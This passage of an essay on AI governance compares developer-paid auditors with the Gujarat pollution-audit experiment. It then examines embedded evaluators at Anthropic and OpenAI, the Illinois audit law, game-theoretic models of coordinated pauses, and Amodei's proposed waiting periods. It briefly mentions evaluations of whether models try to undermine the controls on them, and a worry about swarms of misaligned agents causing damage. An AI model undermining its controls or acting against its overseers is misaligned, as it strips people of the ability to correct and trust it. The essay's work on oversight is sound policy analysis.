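The best evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect measurement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different system. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old arrangement. In the other, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports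 were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator.

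The experiment shows that outside auditors can be nearly useless when the company they audit controls their income. It also suggests that honest measurement changes behaviour when somebody can punish a bad result. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. The auditors also had the advantage of measuring what came out of the chimney, whereas European carmakers were tested in laboratories and learned to pass those tests.

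The same conflict of interest exists in AI. A developer that selects and pays its evaluator can choose a more agreeable one next time. Refusing the fee only partly solves this, because the evaluator still needs the developer to grant it access again. Measurements can also be repeated in AI, since a government institute could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same model.

Random assignment would be harder because it requires a pool of capable auditors, and few organisations can test the most advanced models. Paying auditors for accuracy requires a true figure to compare with their reports. Inspectors who measure the same chimney should get similar results, but competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model meets a threshold, so a biased verdict is difficult to expose.

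### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company, where they can examine how it trains and uses its models as well as test the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But embedded evaluators have a weaker position, because the company can choose not to renew their access, whereas bank supervisors have legal authority to be there.

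Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

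METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it free use of their models. Accenture, a consultancy, also works as an evaluator for Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Their concern is reasonable, given the evidence from Gujarat.

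A right to publish does not guarantee that readers can check the findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied on Anthropic's August report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which preceded the embedded team, used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

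Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. This argument is serious and applies to most of what a deeply embedded evaluator is likely to learn. METR could still publish its conclusions, list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and say that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, which an outsider with no access could not have known.

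OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

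Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. They accept no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and approves each member of the team. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house, but its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release.

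Transluce writes that the assessors' access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar concern from Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group. She said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

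*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another of Apollo's conditions. The team may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also weakens one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company, which is that employees know where the tests fall short.

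### Government institutes and state audits

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither needs developers' fees. But both test unreleased models by agreement with the companies, and a developer can usually limit what they see. They publish some of their results, but they cannot require access or block a release. The European Commission can require access and block a release under the AI Act.

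Illinois has chosen private auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first American law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the materials it needs (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

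| Evaluator | Who pays | What it sees | Can it publish? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Yes, subject to redactions | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR so far | More limited rights than METR | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing power from OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Yes, on released models and subject to redactions | No, but it reports to a committee that can |
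| British and American institutes | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to share | Some results | No |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer | All the materials the audit needs | Developer publishes a summary and redacted report | No |

Under the Illinois system, as under the old one in Gujarat, the audited company hires the auditor. The ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the auditor will still want next year's contract. The audit covers whether the developer followed its framework, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without asking whether those tests were any good. A yearly audit will also often arrive too late to affect a release as quick as Astra's.

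An Illinois auditor's report also goes to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers therefore have some reason to fear an honest report, as Gujarat's dirtiest plants did. The state could strengthen the system considerably by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a levy on developers, and having a sample of their work retested.

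SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would in its early form have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers who volunteered for certification would have received some protection against lawsuits. A certifier could have withdrawn its approval but not halted a release. Certifiers would probably have depended on developers' fees, and if developers could choose their certifier, they would have had reason to pick the least demanding one. If that certifier missed a danger, the developer's legal protection would still have weakened victims' claims.

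AB 1405 proposed to regulate auditors by requiring them to enrol with a state agency and allowing the public to report misconduct. The bill would have left payment and access arrangements largely unchanged and given auditors no power over releases. A public register would still have helped with one weakness of the Gujarat system, where an auditor could report false readings for years without damaging its wider reputation.

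## When a mandated threshold does better, and when it does worse

An outside evaluator can establish that a model has crossed a threshold, but a developer that then stops work falls behind rivals that continue. A law can make all of them stop, so it works better than a company's own promise when competition keeps developers from holding back. It works worse when lawmakers pick a bad threshold or the work moves somewhere the law doesn't apply.

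### Two developers deciding whether to pause

Suppose two developers' models have reached the same threshold, and each developer must decide whether to pause until its safeguards are ready. The payoffs are invented.

| | Second developer pauses | Second developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| First developer pauses | Each gets 10 | First gets 2, second gets 14 |
| First developer continues | First gets 14, second gets 2 | Each gets 8 |

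Each developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, continuing yields 14 instead of 10, and if the rival continues, it yields 8 instead of 2. Both developers therefore continue and get 8 each, although each would get 10 if both paused. Exchanging promises to pause doesn't help, because each would gain 4 by breaking its promise while the other kept its own.

A law makes pausing the better choice for a developer, whatever its rival does, if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) exceeds 6. If the regulator detects 30% of breaches, the fine must be more than 20, which is more than a developer could earn from any outcome in the table. If the regulator detects 90%, a fine of 7 is enough. With an expected penalty between 4 and 6, each developer would keep pausing only while it trusted the other to do the same.

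Now suppose a joint pause is worth 15 to each developer, perhaps because both fear a disaster that would ruin the whole industry. A developer that is sure of its rival prefers 15 to 14 and pauses without any fine. One that expects its rival to continue still prefers 8 to 2. If s is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is better when

15s + 2(1 − s) > 14s + 8(1 − s)

Without a penalty, each of two developers needs to be more than 6/7 (about 86%) sure that the other will pause. A verified agreement can provide that confidence if the verification is good. If any one of five rivals could spoil the pause, a developer needs to be about 97% sure of each. Even a mild penalty helps, since an expected penalty of 2.5 lowers the confidence two developers need in each other from 86% to 50%.

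It is hard to tell which of these games AI developers are playing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours. But developers would welcome a joint pause in either game, because everyone prefers 10 to 8. If they kept a pause that they could break without penalty, that would be much better evidence that they are playing the second game.

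### What formal models of the race add

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest capability after subtracting its level of precaution wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precaution. Enmity between teams also ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

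If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can set its precautions as high as its lead divided by the level of enmity and still win. If it set them any higher, the other team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's precautions are 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, precautions rise to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%.

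Additional teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can too, because a team that learns a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. Placing outside evaluators inside every developer has this drawback if their findings reach competitors. Evaluators could limit it by reporting whether a developer is keeping its pause but not how capable its model is.

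*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han et al., 2022) examines penalties. Developers in its model choose between a careful route and a faster, riskier one, and tend to copy whichever has brought larger gains. A disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk. If disasters are very likely, developers choose the careful route without any rule. If disasters are unlikely, the fast route is better for everyone. Developers take risks that leave them all worse off only when the likelihood of disaster is between these extremes.

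A blanket penalty on the fast route helps when the risk is in the middle range but does harm when it is low. Suppose the fast route earns 10 and the careful one 7, and a 5% chance of an accident costing 20 reduces the fast route's expected value to 9. A fine of 3 would push the developer onto the careful route, and society would lose 2.

Han and colleagues propose letting developers decide whether to sign a safety agreement and penalising only those who sign and then break it. Developers then tend to sign if restraint is worthwhile, but not otherwise. California's SB 53 has some of this structure, although large developers must write a framework.

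Voluntary agreements do well in the model partly because the developer that takes the risk also suffers the disaster. If other people suffer most of the harm, developers will stay out of agreements that the public would want them to sign. Voluntary agreements also need someone to detect and punish breaches, and the pledges AI companies made in Seoul and at the White House had no penalties.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a newer model by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, adds regulators who can neglect their work. In this model, developers build trustworthy systems only if regulators have a reason to do their job, for example because the government rewards good regulators or because users stop trusting AI when regulators are lax. None of these models uses data on real developers, so they show which conditions matter but not how much.

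### Shavell's four tests

The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage dangerous conduct. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits brought after harm with rules set in advance. He asks who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. These questions also matter for voluntary thresholds, because a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would have good reason to set itself a strict threshold.

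Developers know more about their own models than regulators do, which is an argument for letting them set their own thresholds. But governments may know more about what terrorists have tried and which defences are weak, and an agency with access to several developers could compare them. The developers' advantage would also shrink if evaluators embedded in their companies reported to a regulator.

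The ability to pay matters most for the worst disasters. Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News. If one of its models had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, preventing this would be worth up to $20 billion to the public, but only $1.3 billion to the shareholders, who cannot lose more than the whole company. For the shareholders of a start-up worth $5 billion, it would be worth $5 million.

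A large developer could pay for a smaller disaster. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company the size of Anthropic could cover that, but most of its smaller competitors could not.

Victims may be unable to prove who harmed them. If somebody plans an attack with the help of several chatbots, or runs a downloaded model on a private computer, a court may never learn which developer's model made the attack possible. Lawsuits are easier when a developer's own agents do the damage. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in. This test therefore favours mandated thresholds more for misuse than for accidents during testing.

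Lawsuits cost little unless harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check every firm continuously. Checking is still cheap, though, because there are so few frontier developers. If each of the twelve developers with published frameworks had a team the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, the industry would need 72 evaluators, and finding that many people with the right skills would probably be harder than paying them.

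Shavell concluded that combining liability with regulation is often best for society. Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that liability can do more than AI companies admit. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She also expects investors to avoid a company that admits its product could be catastrophic. Both she and Amodei want new safety laws in addition to liability, and thezvi agrees with Amodei that liability alone is not enough.

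Teachout's expectation about investors has not held up well. Two months after she wrote, investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion despite its chief executive's public warnings. They may think a catastrophe is unlikely, but they also know they can't lose more than they paid for their shares.

### Anthropic's waiting period and the law it wants

Anthropic provided an unusually direct comparison between a voluntary limit and a mandated one on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. He still opposed a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have these elements:

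- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it in-house, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen this wait.
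- Companies could not train or deploy models above set capability thresholds unless they had improved safety and security to match.

The last element is a mandated capability threshold in the full sense. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an agency would set both the thresholds and the safety requirements, and could block a model even if it posed no imminent danger. That power is broader than the FRONTIER Act's emergency order. Hot Air is hostile to Amodei, but its summary is consistent with Mathur's.

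The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work.

Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January for its next model, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to catch misuse. It also delayed full internal use of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company moved more than 100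 additional employees to safety and security, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The disclosure makes the delay easier to believe, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky, but it also means the essay's most newsworthy measure was not new. The company also kept selling improved products, and updated its Mythos and Fable models ten days before its shares began trading.

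### What the gap between 14 and 90 days shows

Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted. Competition may explain the difference. Amodei wrote in his essay that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a 14-day delay would use up about a sixth of its lead, and a delay of 60 to 90 days would use up at least two-thirds. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement with a leap in its Gemini models, so Anthropic had reason to doubt that its rivals would wait too.

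However, this comparison overstates how much the wait delays research, because researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research 25% faster, work that takes 100 days with the old model takes 80 with the new one. A 100-day wait therefore sets research back by only 20 days, a fifth of the wait.

| Speed of research with the new model | Setback from 14 days | Setback from 60 days | Setback from 90 days |
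|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A waiting period therefore slows research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, and more as AI's contribution grows. It also limits how often models can improve their successors. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26.

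Anthropic may have been able to wait longer than 14 days, since it had already delayed its next model by six weeks. Amodei may have chosen a short period to test the idea, or asked Congress for a long one because he expected it to agree to a shorter one. The gap between the two periods doesn't show that Anthropic would readily obey a 90-day rule, or that 90 days would be enough.

A promise to wait 60 days if named rivals did the same would be stronger evidence that competition was the obstacle. Tech Trenches describes a June pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did, so the company has made a conditional promise before.

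Some critics think the measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI gets out of control after six more generations, six waits of 14 days would delay this by 84 days. He generously assumes that research stops during each wait. With the setbacks in the table, the delay would be 17 to 42 days.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. In the game above, a developer that stops alone gets the worst result, but Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should not consider its commercial losses when deciding whether to stop.

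Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, as saying that even the proposed legal wait is "too fast". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them in practice. He noted that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. His doubt will be easy to test if somebody introduces a strong bill, because Anthropic will have to support or oppose it.

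Others object that the law would protect the leading companies. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing, evaluators and delays much more easily than one trying to catch up. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $500 million. Exempting small companies would help most of them, but not a challenger close to the frontier.

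A mandated waiting period might backfire if the law compared each new model with the best existing one. Only the leader would have to wait, and its challengers could use the time to catch up.

### When the law sets a bad threshold

Experts disagree widely about where a legal threshold should be. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models above a compute threshold. The thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, would exceed three of the four thresholds listed. One proposal would also ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25, slightly more than the estimated compute used for the original GPT-4 in 2023.

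A ban on training above a certain scale would have prevented many useful models if the danger begins at a much larger scale. It would also have missed some of the danger if smaller models can be dangerous. Several proposals therefore include regular reviews. One would have governments meet at least once a year, and two researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. A legislature cannot work that fast, so it would have to delegate the revisions to an agency.

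The agency might not know enough to decide well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They say case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". But a developer applying its own threshold has to rely on much the same tests. If they are right, their argument favours a ban, or a limit on something easier to measure, over both voluntary and mandated capability thresholds.

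Developers could also use a series of small improvements to avoid a rule that applies only to "significantly" more capable models. Ten improvements of 5% each compound to a gain of 63%, although none looks significant by itself. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the one that last completed a waiting period.

Governments sometimes restrict AI without setting a threshold in advance. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government acted much faster than a legislature could, but other developers learned little about which capability would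 trigger the same response. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

An expert agency would be easier to capture, meaning it might come to serve the companies it regulates. It would deal with a handful of firms, depend on them for information and recruit from the same small group of specialists as they do. Teachout argues that companies can control a new regulator more easily than established ones, and wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to enforce the law too. Companies would then face many enforcers who might disagree, but a weak federal agency could not excuse the companies on its own.

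### Where the restricted work could go

A mandated threshold covers more developers than a single company's promise, so it usually causes less displacement. But like the price limit on cotton futures, it can still leave close substitutes uncovered.

If a law applied only to released models, a developer could still use its best model in-house to speed up research. Amodei's principles cover training and internal use, but a regulator would need people inside the company to enforce them. A compute threshold leaves another gap, because customers can turn to a smaller developer whose efficient model falls just below it.

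Companies could also move abroad, although not quickly. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that frontier developers could not move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state's laws can reach companies that do business there. He supports Governor Newsom's plan, which would, among other things, let California cap the computing power a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin's argument is convincing for a rule that needs to work for a year, but over five years a company could put its new teams and data centres elsewhere.

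The most common objection concerns China. Hot Air complains that Amodei's law would bind only American developers. According to Amodei, Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. If a 90-day wait set American research back by 18 days per generation, a six-month lead would last ten generations. If it set research back by 45 days, the lead would last four. This assumes that Chinese developers keep their current pace. The American lead could therefore survive some delays, but without an agreement with China, enough long ones would eliminate it. In response, Amodei proposes combining the law with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips.

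Displacement to China would also affect misuse before it affected the race for the best model. An attacker needs only a capable enough model, not the best one, and many Chinese models are available for anyone to download. American safeguards would delay such an attacker at most until a suitable model appeared elsewhere.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to pause

In the second game, a verified agreement was enough. But American antitrust law, mainly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a pact to delay products could easily count as one.

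Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

Agreements between rivals can also make the public less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers that met to agree on a pause could likewise agree on weak safeguards.

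Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Teachout opposes any immunity for AI companies because, she argues, they can already share safety information legally, and a cartel would be less afraid of lawsuits.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggests that developers could each agree to pause when a shared auditor finds a dangerous capability in any of their models. This might raise antitrust problems, since each developer would know that the others had signed. The paper also considers a legal duty to pause, which would avoid most of these problems because companies would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement with their competitors. Congress could also let a regulator approve specific pauses while keeping agreements on prices or customers illegal.

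Antitrust law strengthens the case for a mandate even when developers would willingly pause together, because they may need the government's permission to do so.

### The conditions that favour each kind

Different conditions can apply to different thresholds at the same company. The ratings in the last column are judgements about how directly anyone has observed the effect.

| Condition | Threshold it favours | Strength of the evidence |
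|---|---|---|
| The developer itself suffers most of the harm, as when thieves steal its weights | Voluntary | Moderate. Exchanges tended to keep limits that protected their own members, but AI developers reveal little about their security. |
| Complying is cheap and outsiders can see who has done it | Voluntary, with public progress reports | Moderate. Carmakers kept their promise on automatic brakes, but this is one case. |
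| Complying is expensive and rivals gain from one company's restraint | Mandated, with an expected penalty above the gain from a breach | Moderate. European carmakers missed their voluntary target, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. |
| Each developer would pause if it were sure of the others | A verified agreement, probably with legal permission | Weak. The support comes from theory. |
| A disaster could cost more than the developer is worth | Mandated, together with liability | Strong in theory, but no AI disaster has tested it. |
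| Knowledge of the danger changes quickly | Voluntary, or mandated with an agency that can revise the threshold | Moderate. Compute thresholds go out of date, and Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its own thresholds. |
| The work can easily move to another firm or country | Mandated, with coverage of the closest substitutes | Moderate for futures markets, weak for AI. |
| The developer chooses and pays its own evaluator | Neither, until somebody else appoints and pays the evaluator | Strong for pollution, thanks to the experiment in Gujarat, but untested in AI. |
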